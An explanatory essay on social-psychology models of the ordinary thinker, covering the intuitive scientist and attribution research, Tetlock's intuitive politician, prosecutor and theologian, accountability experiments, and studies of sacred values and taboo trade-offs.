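# The intuitive scientist and Tetlock's intuitive politicians, prosecutors and theologians

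## In what sense is an ordinary person an intuitive scientist?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have pictured the ordinary person as an intuitive scientist, who watches what others do, forms hypotheses about the causes and predicts what will happen next, much as a researcher would. They have also pictured people as statisticians, who estimate frequencies from samples, and as economists, who choose whatever promises the most benefit. In 2002 the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that these pictures leave out the social side of thinking. He proposed three more: the politician, who must justify views and decisions to an audience; the theologian, who protects values that a community holds sacred; and the prosecutor, who enforces its rules. Each is a frame of mind rather than a type of person, and almost anyone can enter any of them.

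Functionalist metaphors like these describe what thinking is for by likening the ordinary thinker to some kind of professional. Nobody can call a piece of reasoning a mistake without some idea of what the reasoner was trying to do, so the same behaviour can be judged differently under different metaphors. Suppose a manager tells her staff that a project will finish in June, learns the next day that a supplier is running late, and goes on saying June. She has done badly as a scientist, because she has ignored evidence, but she may have done rather well as a politician if the people who decide on her promotion dislike a change of mind more than a missed date.

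### From Heider to Kelley

The idea of the ordinary person as an intuitive scientist goes back to Fritz Heider's book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, describe how Heider took a problem from the study of perception. We see an object as stable although the light on it keeps changing. Similarly, an observer has to find a stable character in someone who is loud on Monday and quiet on Tuesday. The observer does this by making an attribution, a judgment about what caused an action, and deciding how much was due to the actor and how much to the situation. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare this to working out whether a balloon holds helium by watching it rise and subtracting the effect of the wind.

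Harold Kelley turned Heider's suggestion into a procedure in 1967. He borrowed John Stuart Mill's rule that a cause is whatever is present when the effect is present and absent when the effect is absent. Kelley proposed that laypeople apply this rule by asking three questions. Do other people act the same way towards this person or thing (consensus)? Does the actor act this way only towards this person or thing (distinctiveness)? Does the actor act this way time after time (consistency)? Kelley likened the procedure to the analysis of variance, a statistical technique scientists use to divide the variation in a set of results among its possible causes.

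Alicke and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has hurt her roommate Betty's feelings and wonders whether she is at fault. Two different sets of evidence would lead her to opposite answers.

| What Alice asks | Evidence that points to Betty | Evidence that points to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: do other people hurt Betty's feelings? | Yes, many do | No, hardly anyone does |
| Distinctiveness: is Betty the only one Alice hurts? | Yes, more or less | No, Alice hurts many people |
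| Consistency: does it keep happening between them? | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion | Betty is easily hurt | Alice is tactless |

In the middle column, the hurt feelings depend on whether Betty is present, whoever else is in the room, while in the right-hand column they depend on whether Alice is. If the trouble had occurred only once, consistency would be low, and Alice could reasonably blame something about the occasion, such as a bad night's sleep.

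People do reason like this, up to a point. In *Attribution Theory and Judgment under Uncertainty*, a report from the mid-1970s, Fischhoff describes a test in which a researcher gave people all three kinds of information about simple events, such as John laughing at a comedian, and asked for the probable cause. Each kind of information affected their answers, and they also leaned towards explanations that lay in John himself. For some years psychologists thought that people largely ignored consensus, but Alicke and colleagues judge that claim exaggerated and partly a product of how researchers asked the question.

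A more serious limit is that Kelley's questions don't cover intention. If one wedding guest slips and lands in the cake and another shoves it over out of spite, the answers to Kelley's questions will be the same for both, so long as the two have the same history with cakes. That may be enough for someone who wants only to predict the next accident, but someone deciding whom to blame mainly needs to know what each guest intended.

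### The intuitive psychologist and the fundamental attribution error

The balloon comparison implies what Kelley called the discounting principle, that an observer should not attribute an action to character when the situation already explains it well enough. The best-known evidence that people break this rule comes from an experiment in Jones and Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), whose result surprised the experimenters. In it, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba that either defended or criticised Castro. The exam question, printed above the answer, either let the writer pick a side or dictated one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

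When the writer had a free choice, the students took the essay at its word, placing the writer of the defence at 59.6 on average and the writer of the criticism at 17.4. When the question had dictated the side, a reader who fully discounted the essay would have given both writers about the same score. The actual averages were 44.1 and 22.9, so knowing about the assignment had only halved the gap, from 42 points to 21.

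Estimates for the writer of the compulsory defence varied far more than those in any other condition, because some students took the essay nearly at face value and others disregarded it almost entirely. Jones and Harris suspected that some students had overlooked the instruction or had not believed it, so they ran a second experiment to check. They concluded that people do allow for constraints, though perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

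The effect itself is well established. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated 28 published experiments, ran a version with 7,197 people and essays on the death penalty. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, readers placed writers who had to argue for it at 10.98 and writers who had to argue against it at 4.45, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. Few findings in the project were as strong. The size of the effect may depend on culture. In the original study, the gap was about seven and a half points among American students and little more than two among Japanese students.

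In 1977 Lee Ross, a social psychologist at Stanford, gave the tendency its most famous name, the fundamental attribution error, which means giving too much weight to character and too little to the situation. (Other writers call it overattribution, or the correspondence bias.) The name appeared in his chapter on "the intuitive psychologist", which is the intuitive scientist trying to understand people. One contributor to a set of tributes to Ross, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, credits him with making "intuitive psychologist" part of the profession's vocabulary. In *Shortcomings in the attribution process*, Ross and Anderson (1982) note that psychology had at last granted people the same status as the scientists who study them. They then list what can go wrong with any scientist, and so with an ordinary person too: faulty theories, biased data and inadequate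 methods.

Ross's own demonstration, with Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz, used a quiz game. The experimenters randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants. Questioners wrote hard questions from their own knowledge, and contestants got about four in ten right. Afterwards, the contestants and observers who had watched the game rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, but the questioners did not rate themselves any higher. Everyone knew that the questioners had chosen the topics and could look knowledgeable by asking only about things they knew.

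Whether these judgments deserve the name of error is less clear than the textbooks suggest. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, works out when a compulsory essay really tells the reader nothing. Two things must hold. Whoever handed out the sides must have paid no attention to the writers' opinions, and the instruction must have pressed equally hard on writers of every opinion. Readers evidently doubt the latter. They expect a reluctant writer to produce something halfway between the instruction and his own view. Jennings puts this as a formula for the position an essay will take on average:

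*expected position = a(1 − s) + ps*

Here *a* is the writer's attitude, *p* the position the instructor asked for, and *s* the strength of the instruction, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). Suppose positions run from negative (against) to positive (for), and the instructor asks for +2 with a strength of one half. A supporter at +2 will write an essay at +2, while an opponent at −2 will on average write a neutral one. So a wholehearted essay gives readers some reason to suspect that the writer is a supporter, even when the position was assigned. Consistent with this account, Klein and colleagues found that the more persuasive readers thought the essay was, the more strongly they took it to show what the writer believed.

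Researchers have raised similar doubts about the quiz game. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, ran five studies to test whether observers ignore the questioner's advantage or merely estimate it imperfectly. The observers took it into account and estimated its size surprisingly well. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, argue more generally that researchers had been comparing people with the wrong benchmark. It treats the situation as explaining an act either fully or not at all, but most real pressures only make an act more likely.

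This does not fully excuse the readers of the essays. Jennings points to studies in which the writers had reported their own views, and readers' guesses were closer to the position in the essay than to what the writer thought. The readers' reasoning may well be consistent with their assumptions, but the assumptions are wrong, probably because people overestimate how hard it is to argue for something they don't believe. Gilbert and Malone use the word "error" for any departure from the rational baseline, whatever its causes or consequences. That convention is defensible, but it means that whether a judgment counts as an error depends on who chose the baseline and what they thought the reader was doing.

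### The statistician and the economist

Psychologists were also impressed by the intuitive statistician at first and disappointed later. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed experiments on "man as an intuitive statistician" and concluded that people's estimates broadly follow the quantities that should matter according to probability theory. For instance, people who watch someone draw red and blue marbles from an urn can say quite accurately what share is red. By 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had reviewed the growing literature and found the intuitive statistician, in words that Fischhoff quotes, "quite confused by the conceptual demands of probabilistic inference tasks".

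The marbles show how both verdicts could be right. If 70 per cent of the marbles are red, the best policy is to guess red every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess blue on a fair number of draws. Someone who knows the proportion but uses it badly, by guessing red 70 per cent of the time and blue 30 per cent, will be right on only 58 per cent of draws (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

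Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky added the most influential charge, that people neglect base rates. A base rate is how common something is before one looks at the particular case. Suppose a room holds 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a personality sketch fits 60 per cent of engineers but only 20 per cent of lawyers. It then fits 18 of the engineers and 14 of the lawyers, so the chance that a person who fits the sketch is an engineer is 18 out of 32, or 56 per cent. If the room instead holds 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the sketch fits 42 engineers and 6 lawyers, and the chance rises to 42 out of 48, or 88 per cent. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people sketches with the two mixtures, people judged by resemblance and ignored the mix of professions, so their answers hardly differed.

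Fischhoff found it odd that attribution researchers described people as capable processors of information while judgment researchers, often working with similar problems, described them as inept. He thought much of the contrast came from the researchers' own habits. Attribution researchers mostly asked what people concluded, whereas judgment researchers asked how far the conclusion was from a correct answer and looked for cases where it was far off.

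The intuitive economist is the same person at the moment of choice. Ward Edwards brought this picture into psychology in 1954, from the economists' theory of rational decision. Its usual standard is expected utility. For each option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each to the chooser (its utility) by its probability, and add up the products:

*EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ*

A rational chooser takes the option with the highest total, so the wording of a choice should make no difference as long as the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

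People are more willing to travel to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying two items, one for $15 and one for $125, and told them that another branch, twenty minutes away, sold one of the two for $5 less. When the discount was on the cheap item, 68 per cent said they would make the trip, compared with 29 per cent when it was on the expensive one. The total bill, the saving and the journey are the same in both cases, so someone who weighs five dollars against twenty minutes should give the same answer. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with updated goods and prices and found a gap in the same direction but less than half as large, with 49 per cent against 32.

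In all these experiments the participant works alone on a problem that has a right answer, defined by a formal discipline: Mill's logic of causes, probability theory or utility theory. The participant will not have to deal with anyone involved in the task afterwards. No one will ask the reader of the Castro essay to defend his estimate, and no one, including the essayist, gains or loses by it.

### Tetlock's alternative

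Tetlock objected that life outside the laboratory is seldom like that. In *Social Functionalist Frameworks for Judgment and Choice* (2002), he starts from demands that groups make on their members. People must answer to one another for their decisions, keep certain values out of everyday bargaining, and make sure that rule-breakers do not get away with it. He calls the states of mind in which people try to meet these demands the politician, the theologian and the prosecutor, respectively.

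Tetlock describes the politician, prosecutor and theologian mindsets in the same way, each with a trigger, a goal, a set of coping strategies and a condition that switches it off. The prosecutor mindset is triggered by the impression that offences are going unpunished, and its goal is to restore respect for the rules. Its strategies include suspicion of excuses and a readiness to see harm as intended. The mindset subsides once the offender has been punished, and the same person may then become quite willing to consider mitigating circumstances, such as the offender's difficult childhood. The trigger for the politician is an audience that matters and may ask for reasons, and for the theologian it is a threat to something sacred.

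The template changes how the earlier experiments should be interpreted. If the fundamental attribution error is a flaw in an amateur scientist's method, it should appear more or less wherever people explain behaviour. But it shrinks when people expect to have to justify their judgments, as we would expect if it depended on what they are trying to do. An intuitive prosecutor might even defend the error by arguing that a reputation for rejecting excuses deters offenders. Likewise, a person who leaves a base rate out of a calculation may have failed to see its relevance, or may have seen it and refused to use it.

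This account may look too convenient, because a psychologist with enough professions to choose from never has to call any behaviour a mistake. A juror who blames a careless driver harshly is a prosecutor. If he is lenient, he is a politician who has sensed that the other jurors are lenient. If he refuses to discuss the matter, he is a theologian. An account that fits every possible verdict does not explain the one he gave, and its defenders could always invent a seventh profession if none of the first six fit.

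Tetlock sets two conditions for accepting such a metaphor. It must rest on a demand that recurs in social life, which rules out inventing a profession to suit one awkward result. It must also lead to what he calls middle-range theories, which are narrow enough to test. These must specify how people will cope with the demand, and under what conditions a supposed bias will weaken, disappear or no longer count as a bias. He concedes that testing these theories could not refute the metaphor itself. He calls research programmes built on such metaphors "exhaustible" but not falsifiable, because they end when they stop producing new ideas worth testing and researchers move on. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had said much the same about research programmes in physics.

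That answers about half of the objection. The narrow theories can be refuted. If people who expected to justify themselves had overattributed just as much as everyone else, a particular theory about accountability would have been wrong, and the politician metaphor could not have rescued it. The metaphor itself would have survived, but its older rivals also survive when particular theories based on them fail. An economist can always explain why a shopper drives across town to get $5 off a $15 item by assuming that she also enjoys bargains. Jennings, too, fitted a model to one set of students' judgments by trying different values for the strength of the instruction until the model matched them. If immunity to refutation is a reason to reject the intuitive politician, it is also a reason to reject the intuitive scientist.

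Exhaustibility cannot justify any single use of a metaphor. A research programme may be thriving while a particular diagnosis based on it is worthless. A judgment can also serve a useful purpose without being true. Judging a careless driver harshly may deter the next one and still be a mistake about this driver. Much depends on whether anyone established the trigger independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An experimenter can do this by telling half the participants, before they form a judgment, that they will have to defend it. Reading a finished argument and concluding that its author was thinking like a prosecutor does not establish the trigger independently.

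## How does expecting to justify oneself change reasoning?

In Tetlock's experiments on the intuitive politician, some participants expect to explain their judgments to another person, an expectation psychologists call accountability. The others believe their answers are untraceable. By the 1980s, psychologists had found that accountability could make people more careful, more conformist or more stubborn. For example, negotiators who had to answer to their own side were slower to compromise, while people who expected to justify a verdict weighed the trial evidence more evenly. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found this evidence confusing on the surface and set out to show when each effect occurs.

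### The social contingency model

Their experiment tested Tetlock's social contingency model, which assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think harder than necessary. Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, lists three other motives that the model allows for: understanding the world, getting good value out of relationships and asserting one's independence. Any of these can conflict with the wish for approval. An employee who prides herself on her independence, for example, may contradict her boss to show that she can. But most of the model's predictions depend on the desire for approval, the desire to avoid effort, whether people know what the audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

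Suppose a school governor will have to tell a meeting of parents whether she thinks the school should close its kitchen. If she knows that the parents want to keep it and she has not yet taken a position, the easiest way to win their approval is to adopt their view, since people rarely demand a rigorous defence of something they already believe. If she doesn't know what the parents think, she has to imagine what a critic on either side might say and check whether she could answer, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If she is on record as having voted for closure last month, changing her mind would make her look weak, so she will put most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering.

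People cannot simply agree with an audience that is openly split. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, distinguish two responses. Some people avoid the decision by handing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving. Others put in more effort and look for a compromise that takes both sides seriously.

### Testing the three strategies

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group expected complete anonymity. The others expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. The experimenters described this partner as consistently liberal, as consistently conservative, or not at all. Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their attitudes on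 a scale, and the other half did so afterwards, when they had already committed themselves to a position.

Two coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3, and one who also worked out when each consideration should prevail scored 5.

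| Expected partner | Attitude, thoughts first | Complexity, thoughts first | Attitude, stand first | Complexity, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

*Attitudes run from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).*

Participants who wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand shifted their attitudes by about 0.7 points towards a partner they knew was liberal and 0.4 points towards one they knew was conservative. Most participants were liberal, which probably limited the shift towards the conservative. Participants who knew nothing about the partner hardly changed their attitudes, but they wrote the most complex thoughts of any group. When people had already taken a stand, accountability made their thoughts simpler.

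These differences are modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged only about 2, so a typical participant did not quite set out two sides of the question.

Some of the results also went against the model. Tetlock had expected people to agree with a known audience almost automatically, to save themselves the trouble of thinking. But participants who marked the scale straight away barely shifted, even though they knew whom they would be facing. Agreeing seems to have taken some effort, perhaps because people were trying to see the issue as their partner would. Commitment alone did not lead to bolstering, which appeared only when participants had someone to convince. Those who took a stand anonymously wrote thoughts about as complex as those who had not yet taken one.

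Studies of working life provide examples of the same strategies. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band" shifts, in which people adopt their audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about an advertisement with advertising professionals and found that accountability could lead them to stress what their own constituency found acceptable over the most accurate information. As an example of bolstering, Tetlock and colleagues cite a business simulation by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, in which managers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

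### Why accountability corrects some biases and worsens others

Some of Tetlock's early experiments suggested that accountability might be a general remedy for bad judgment. In 1983 he had people read the evidence from a murder trial in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, while those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this bias and remembered more of the evidence. In 1985 he adapted the Castro experiment, using essays on affirmative action. Readers who expected to justify their impressions made more allowance for writers who had been assigned a side.

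The third experiment, which Tetlock and Jae Kim published in 1987, examined calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Accountable participants predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. Merely caring more about the task probably doesn't explain this effect, since other researchers had found that making a judgment more important increased overconfidence.

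Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, then looked for a case where extra thought should do harm and chose the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. They told 160 students that someone called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grade average. Some also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least four students in five had rated each of these details worthless for predicting grades. Other participants received additional relevant information, such as whether he found his courses interesting. The table shows how far predictions were from 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, on a scale with a maximum of 4.0.

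| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant details cut the influence of study hours by a little under half among anonymous participants and by more than four-fifths among accountable ones. The participants' notes suggest why. One accountable student decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another thought that playing sport showed energy, which would help them. A second task, about whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

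According to Tetlock's 2002 article, accountability also makes two other biases worse. One is the compromise effect, the tendency to choose an option because it lies in the middle of the range, such as the second most expensive of three cameras. The other is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones even when there is no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Both choices are easy to defend. The buyer of the middle camera is hard to accuse of being stingy or extravagant, and a gambler who loses at known odds can say she knew the risk.

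Accountability hardly changes other biases. Accountable people still neglect base rates and commit the conjunction fallacy, which means rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone (for example, rating a flood caused by an earthquake as more probable than a flood).

The model can explain all of this by assuming that accountability gives people a reason to look for objections but no new knowledge to help find them. A reader of the Castro essay already knows that students write what the instructor asks for, and only needs a reason to think of it. Someone who has never learned why base rates matter won't imagine a critic bringing them up, and will give the wrong answer more carefully. When the extra information is worthless, as with Robert's tennis, looking harder makes the answer worse.

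Tetlock and Boettger predicted the stronger dilution effect in advance, which makes this explanation more convincing than if Tetlock had produced it only after seeing the results. The boundaries between the groups are less certain, because Sluga lists an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which accountability improved decisions about compound events, which depend on much the same arithmetic as the conjunction fallacy. Tetlock and Boettger also doubt that dilution is always a mistake. People do not mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a student might reasonably assume that the experimenter had a reason for mentioning tennis.

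### Do accountable people only speak more cautiously?

Perhaps accountability changes only what people are willing to say, not how they think. Someone who may have to defend a harsh verdict or a bold prediction has good reason to give a more moderate answer. Psychologists call this a higher response threshold, meaning that people need more evidence before they will say something strong. A higher threshold would make many biases look smaller, because most of the experiments measure bias by how extreme people's answers are.

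The grade predictions count against this. If the accountable students were just being cautious, they should have stayed closer to the average of 3.0 whatever they knew about Robert. But when they knew only his study hours, their predictions were no closer to the average than the other students' were. When further facts pointed the same way, they made more extreme predictions, and in the child-abuse task the difference was larger (3.65 points from the midpoint compared with 2.65).

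In the 1983 and 1985 experiments, some participants learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. They had as much reason to be cautious in what they said as participants who were told beforehand, yet they showed as much bias as people who were not accountable at all. They seem to have already formed an impression by then, so accountability came too late to affect how they read the evidence.

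Tetlock's 2002 article also reports that accountability corrects bias much less under cognitive load, when a second task occupies people's attention. If accountable people were only giving more guarded answers, the second task should matter little, because choosing a moderate number takes little attention. More guarded answers also would not explain why accountable participants remembered more of the trial, or why they made more accurate predictions in the study with Kim. Caution might have lowered their confidence to a more realistic level, but it could not have helped them predict how a stranger had answered a questionnaire.

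Still, the objection is partly right. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students were less confident overall, at 4.39 against 4.71 in the task about Robert. And when Tetlock and colleagues controlled for the liberal and conservative thoughts participants had written down, the shift towards the partner's views shrank but did not disappear, so some of the agreement may have been only for show.

### The observer in the reasoner's head

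People also restrain themselves when nobody is listening, and psychologists disagree about why. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories for supporting evidence, and accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". A smoker who wants to think his habit is harmless may find fault with one study, but he will struggle to dismiss a hundred. In this account, people's own sense of fairness limits their motivated reasoning, which is reasoning driven by something other than the wish to be accurate.

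Tetlock suggested that people care about being able to justify themselves. Most of the audiences they have to satisfy are not impartial. A speaker at a party conference needs a case that party members will accept, which may be much weaker than one that would convince a neutral judge. If Kunda is right, people's restraint in reaching the conclusions they want should depend mainly on the evidence, while if Tetlock is right, it should also depend on the audience.

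The experiment on the four political issues gives Tetlock some support. Participants wrote simpler thoughts when they knew their partner's views than when they didn't. Among those expecting a liberal partner, the liberals wrote simpler thoughts than the conservatives, as if they saw less need to examine a view that the partner shared. If participants had been trying to satisfy an impartial inner observer, both groups should have examined their views equally carefully. But unlike the smoker, none of the participants had a strong personal reason to want a particular answer, so the experiment was not a direct test of Kunda's claim. The two views would also be hard to separate if people acquire the inner observer through years of explaining themselves to others.

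### Reviews and replications since 1999

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded that only a special kind of accountability makes people more self-critical. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reasoned and has a legitimate reason for asking. Employees who report to a manager usually don't meet these conditions, because they know what the manager thinks.

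Most of the later experiments that Sluga reviews found that accountability improved judgment, for example by reducing loss aversion and people's flattering views of themselves. But researchers had generally chosen the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommended, so the studies show what accountability can do under favourable conditions rather than what it usually does. Hall and colleagues (2015), in a review of research on accountability at work, cite studies linking it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance ratings. Even under favourable conditions, accountability may not make judgments more accurate. Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, which reports an experiment with 112 people, found that accountability improved confidence in some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions.

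Few researchers have repeated the classic experiments. Tetlock and Boettger had only ten students in each condition, a small sample for a claim about how accountability interacts with different kinds of evidence. The best-known failure to replicate concerns the difference between process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people who had to justify their process put less money into a failing project than people who had to answer for the outcome. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the study as closely as they could in 2021 and did not find the effect. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists the replication as failed under the title *Deescalation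 strategies*.

Evidence is also mixed for the older idea behind defensive bolstering, that people put more money into a failing investment to justify their earlier choices. FORRT lists one mixed and one failed replication of Staw's original 1976 study, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. These results make it harder to assume that any commitment reliably leads to self-justification, but they do not directly test Tetlock's model, because Staw's study was about personal responsibility rather than an expected audience.

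### Forecasters who had to explain and forecasters who had to be right

Most laboratory studies have favoured process accountability, but they usually lasted a single session and used tasks where the experimenters already knew the right answer. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. There were 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave all the forecasters in the main comparison the same training, then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process or both. Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating,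 and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it occurs, the score is

*(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125*

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. When the researchers averaged the forecasts in each group, the group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group held accountable for process scored 0.33, and the group held accountable for both scored 0.30. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller and appeared only on questions from later in the season.

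The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their predictions after reading 10.6 per cent of them, compared with 8.2 per cent of the outcome group's. But readers who changed their predictions gained no more accuracy from the process group's explanations than from anyone else's. Intuitive politicians would behave much like the process group, writing more persuasive explanations for an audience that rewarded good ones.

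Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.41 for forecasters who were not accountable at all, but they concede that this group was poorly matched with the others. In the main comparison, forecasters who answered for outcomes received an accuracy score each time a question closed, while those who answered for process learned what had happened but did not get a breakdown of their scores until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback.

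## How do people reason when they defend sacred values or punish rule-breakers?

Participants in the accountability experiments were willing to think about whatever the researchers asked them, but people sometimes refuse to consider a question. A mother whose neighbour asks how much money she would take for her daughter will probably not try to work out a figure. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find such questions offensive as well as hard to answer. An intuitive economist would have no reason to take offence, since a price is only information. The mother is defending a sacred value, as Tetlock's intuitive theologian would.

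Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not weigh it against ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. Racial equality is sacred to many liberals, and individual freedom to many libertarians. Nobody acts as if such a value were infinite, because a hospital that treated life that way would spend its whole budget on the first patient with any chance of survival. The definition therefore describes what a community says it values, which may differ from what its members choose in practice.

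### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

A hospital director who must choose between buying a new scanner and raising salaries faces a routine trade-off, because both are ordinary goods. If he weighs saving a child's life against spending the money on the scanner and salaries, he is making a taboo trade-off. If two children need the only available liver, the trade-off is tragic, because he must weigh one life against another.

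Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about such a director, called Robert. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, he could give the only liver to Johnny or to another boy. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. The table shows how much outrage participants felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

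| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert had to choose between two boys, participants thought better of him if he took his time, whichever boy he saved, but when he weighed a boy's life against money, they thought worse of him for taking his time, even if he saved the boy. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with the principle that "to compare is to destroy". If Robert needs a long time to decide whether Johnny is worth $1 million, he has already treated Johnny's life as something with a price.

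The evidence is weaker for the case where Robert kept the money. Participants were only slightly more outraged when he decided slowly than when he decided quickly, and the difference was not statistically significant, although they did want to punish the slow Robert more. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) found that people judge immoral decisions more harshly, and moral decisions more favorably, when they are made quickly, because speed suggests certainty. This can explain, without sacred values, why participants preferred the Robert who saved Johnny at once. It explains less well why a quick decision made Robert look worse in the tragic version, where neither choice was immoral.

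What counts as taboo depends on the community. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups on campus and asked them about 14 transactions. Some were ordinary, such as paying a house cleaner, while others involved buying such things as votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists objected strongly to these other transactions, but libertarians hardly minded them. The libertarians were angry instead at "moral busy bodies" who wanted to restrict what consenting adults could trade. Socialists also disliked some of the ordinary transactions.

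Tetlock and colleagues explain which trade-offs people consider taboo using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people organise their relationships in four ways. Families share according to need, armies and courts rely on authority, voters count as equals, and buyers and sellers go by price. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies market rules to one of the other three types of relationship. This is why paying a dinner host for the meal is offensive, even though paying the same amount in a restaurant would be proper.

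### Moral outrage and moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues expected people to defend sacred values in two ways. The first is moral outrage, which combines a harsh view of the offender's character, anger, and a wish to punish both the offender and anyone who lets the offence pass. The second is moral cleansing, or acting to reaffirm the threatened value. They predicted that people would feel a need to do this even if they had only thought about a taboo trade-off and rejected it.

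They tested this by asking the students to help a campaign against a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals asked after reading about the taboo transactions rated their willingness to help at 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for those asked before. Conservatives showed a similar difference. In the hospital experiment, people who had read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who had read the tragic one.

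These results do not prove that people felt contaminated. As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, a student who reads a list of things that other people might want to sell may instead conclude that the campaign is more urgent than she had thought. The students also only stated their intentions, and none had to give up any time to act on them.

### Forbidden base rates and heretical counterfactuals

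Sacred values can also restrict which facts people are willing to use. In a third experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10 per cent of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1 per cent in the other three. An intuitive statistician would charge more in the risky towns. Some students also learned that the risky towns were 85 per cent Black and the safe ones 85 per cent white.

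The towns' racial makeup mattered most to students with liberal views on race. On a nine-point scale, their support for charging everyone the same price was 6.6 when the risky towns were mostly Black, 4.8 when the story did not mention race, and 4.5 when the risky towns were mostly white. Tetlock and colleagues call the risk figures a forbidden base rate, because using them offends a moral community even if they are accurate. The conservatives' answers did not depend significantly on the towns' racial makeup, which counts against the theory that conservatives use statistics as an excuse for discrimination.

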